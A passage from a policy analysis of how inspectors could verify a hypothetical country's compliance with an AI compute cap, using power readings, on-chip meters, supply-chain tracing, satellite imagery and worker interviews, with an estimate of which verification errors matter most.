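According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), about 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, so Norland's large site draws about 100 megawatts. Over 90 days it uses 216 million kilowatt-hours. If the chips run at 40% utilisation, they do 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The energy reading can be very accurate, but the conversion to FLOP is much less accurate. Short numbers take less energy to multiply than long ones. Chips also use electricity to move data, lose some of it as leakage, and become less efficient at high clock speeds. The weather has an effect too. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of the work varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

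Norland could let inspectors put a few ordinary meters on the cables into each site, but the inspectors would then have to subtract the power used for cooling and other equipment. A sensor on every chip would avoid that problem, but it would require a million sensors and probably a change in the design of the servers. Baker and colleagues think that someone could model the link between power and operations closely for a given kind of job, but they list this as research still to do and give no figure for the error. Even a fairly accurate model might not be enough, because an error of 10% at this one site would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 30 times the largest training run that MIRI's draft would permit. Power readings are therefore more useful for checking how busy a site was than for ruling out one medium-sized run.

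### Meters inside the chip

A chip could also count its own work. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter in a protected part of the chip records clock cycles or some other measure of activity. The chip signs each reading with a secret key, and inspectors check the signature with a matching public key they received beforehand. The signature proves which chip produced the reading and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the meter counted correctly, so the meter also needs protection against tampering.

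It is also unclear what the meter should count. Clock cycles show how long a chip was active, and multiplying them by the most operations it can do per cycle gives an upper bound on its work. For a chip at 40% utilisation, that bound could be more than twice the work it actually did. O'Gara and colleagues leave open which measure is best and how to make it robust against deliberate manipulation.

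Norland's existing chips are the larger obstacle. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation chips would withstand a determined state, and a hardware flaw usually can't be fixed after manufacture. If Norland had to replace all its H100s to get trustworthy meters, the new chips would cost $30 billion at the price above. An agreement could instead require secure meters only in new chips and wait for the old ones to wear out. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that most of the technical methods they studied would need years of research before they could be used, and they expected inspectors with physical access to do much of the verification until then.

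### Secrets and the safety of the sites

Norland would have good reasons to object to all this. Its register lists its most valuable computing sites, and an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the danger but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Deterrence and physical protection reduced the risk then and could do so again.

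Information about how chips are used is more sensitive than information about who owns them. An inspector can confirm that a chip is an H100 without knowing what it is calculating, but would need access to the model, the data and the code to confirm a training run. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could speed up AI development by spreading breakthroughs, and that even the fear of leaks could push developers to hurry.

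The proposed solution is a shared cluster that both sides secure. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they can trust the results. Norland controls the room and checks everything that leaves it, so it can be sure that the inspectors take out only an agreed answer, which could be a single yes or no. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed such clusters among the things that still had to be built.

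Cameras and meters raise the same worry on a smaller scale, because Norland might suspect that they are being used to spy. Both sides could agree on one simple design, and Norland could take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nobody had added anything. The devices would have no internet connection, and inspectors would read them on site with Norland's staff present, much as nuclear inspectors work today.

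Meters inside chips may be harder to accept. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which would have given American agencies a built-in way to listen to encrypted calls. It was never widely used because of opposition over privacy and security. A meter that reports only a count is far less intrusive, but its makers would have to convince foreign buyers that it does nothing else.

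Military sites would cause the worst disputes. If Norland insisted on exempting one large site, 10% of its declared stock would go unchecked, and inspectors could no longer use their sample to draw any conclusion about the whole stock. A neutral agency might gain access to sites that a rival's inspectors could not, although Baker and colleagues caution that it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state.

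### Chips outside the register

Inspectors learn nothing about an undeclared 29th site by checking Norland's 28 declared sites, however well they do it. They can look for chips missing from the declaration in supply records, through owners and employees, or with overhead imagery.

Supply records are the most promising because so few companies can make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. A state that makes its own chips would have to open its factories to inspectors as well.

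For chips already in the country, inspectors can draw up a balance:

Chips that should be present = chips delivered − chips exported − chips destroyed

Suppose suppliers' records show 1.4 million H100s delivered to Norland, and Norland can prove that it exported or destroyed 400,000. That leaves the 1 million it declared. But if the records miss 5% of the chips that actually arrived, the country has about 74,000 more, or 7% of the cap.

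Nobody knows how complete such records would be, but public sources give some idea. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Another 1.1 million belonged to owners in China it could not name individually, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that housed only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. In Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement, further work could trace most of the rest and leave around a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

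If Norland's delivery records were only as complete as this public tracing, at 78%, then 1.4 million recorded deliveries would imply about 1.8 million actual ones, leaving 400,000 chips out of the balance. This figure is pessimistic, because Epoch AI worked from outside, whereas treaty inspectors could ask suppliers for their sales ledgers, and because a chip with an unknown owner may still have a known destination. However, the number of units missing also depends on the chip model. If the 74,000 chips in the milder case were B200s instead of H100s, they would count as 170,000 units, or 17% of the cap.

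Satellites could find some undeclared sites, because large data centres need cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size. In a small test, a computer program that looked for data centres in satellite images missed four, all below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better, but for now they consider detection doubtful below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. An undeclared site below that size could therefore go unnoticed while holding up to 1% of Norland's cap. Larger sites could also be missed if their owners deliberately hide them, a case that Koopmanschap and Barten say needs much more study.

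The number of buildings to check also rises steeply as the sites get smaller. One cited estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every large data centre in Norland, but not every building that uses as much electricity as a hundred H100s.

A secret site that satellites miss still needs builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the people who built the data centres. They propose that employees regularly meet inspectors in private, so that a meeting doesn't mark anyone out as an informer. States could set up such a programme quickly, but nobody can say how likely it is to work against a government that chooses its staff carefully. It may also become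 less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### Which error matters most

The possible errors in Norland's total can now be put side by side:

| Source of error | Units | Share of the cap | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register out of date | 6,400 | 0.6% | Weekly notices, a third of the chips replaced each year |
| Wrong value for a type | 0–20,000 | 0–2% | None if all chips are H100s; the upper figure if a fifth of the cap is a domestic chip undervalued by 10% |
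| Chips declared as the wrong type | 10,000 | 1% | 388 random checks, 95% chance of detection |
| Undeclared chips | 74,000–400,000 | 7–40% | Delivery records miss 5% or 22% of H100s |
| Total | 90,000–436,000 | 9–44% | |

It would be unwise here to assume a smaller total error because independent errors partly cancel out, as engineers often do. A state that wanted to exceed its limit would not make its errors at random. Baker and colleagues reason that such a state would choose the kind of violation inspectors were least likely to detect, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part.

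For Norland, that part is the search for undeclared chips, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the total at either end of the range. Increasing the sample tenfold, from 388 checks to about 3,900, would remove 9,000 units of uncertainty, while halving the gap in the delivery records from 5% to 2.5% would remove 38,000. Once the basic sample is in place, inspectors would learn more by checking suppliers' ledgers than by checking more chips in the same racks.

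This error should shrink over time if all new chips go on the register when they leave the factory. Norland's undeclared stock could then no longer grow, and its chips would wear out or fall behind newer models. If chips last three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, most of the stock would be gone by the fourth year, though an owner with no legal way to replace old chips might well keep them running for longer.
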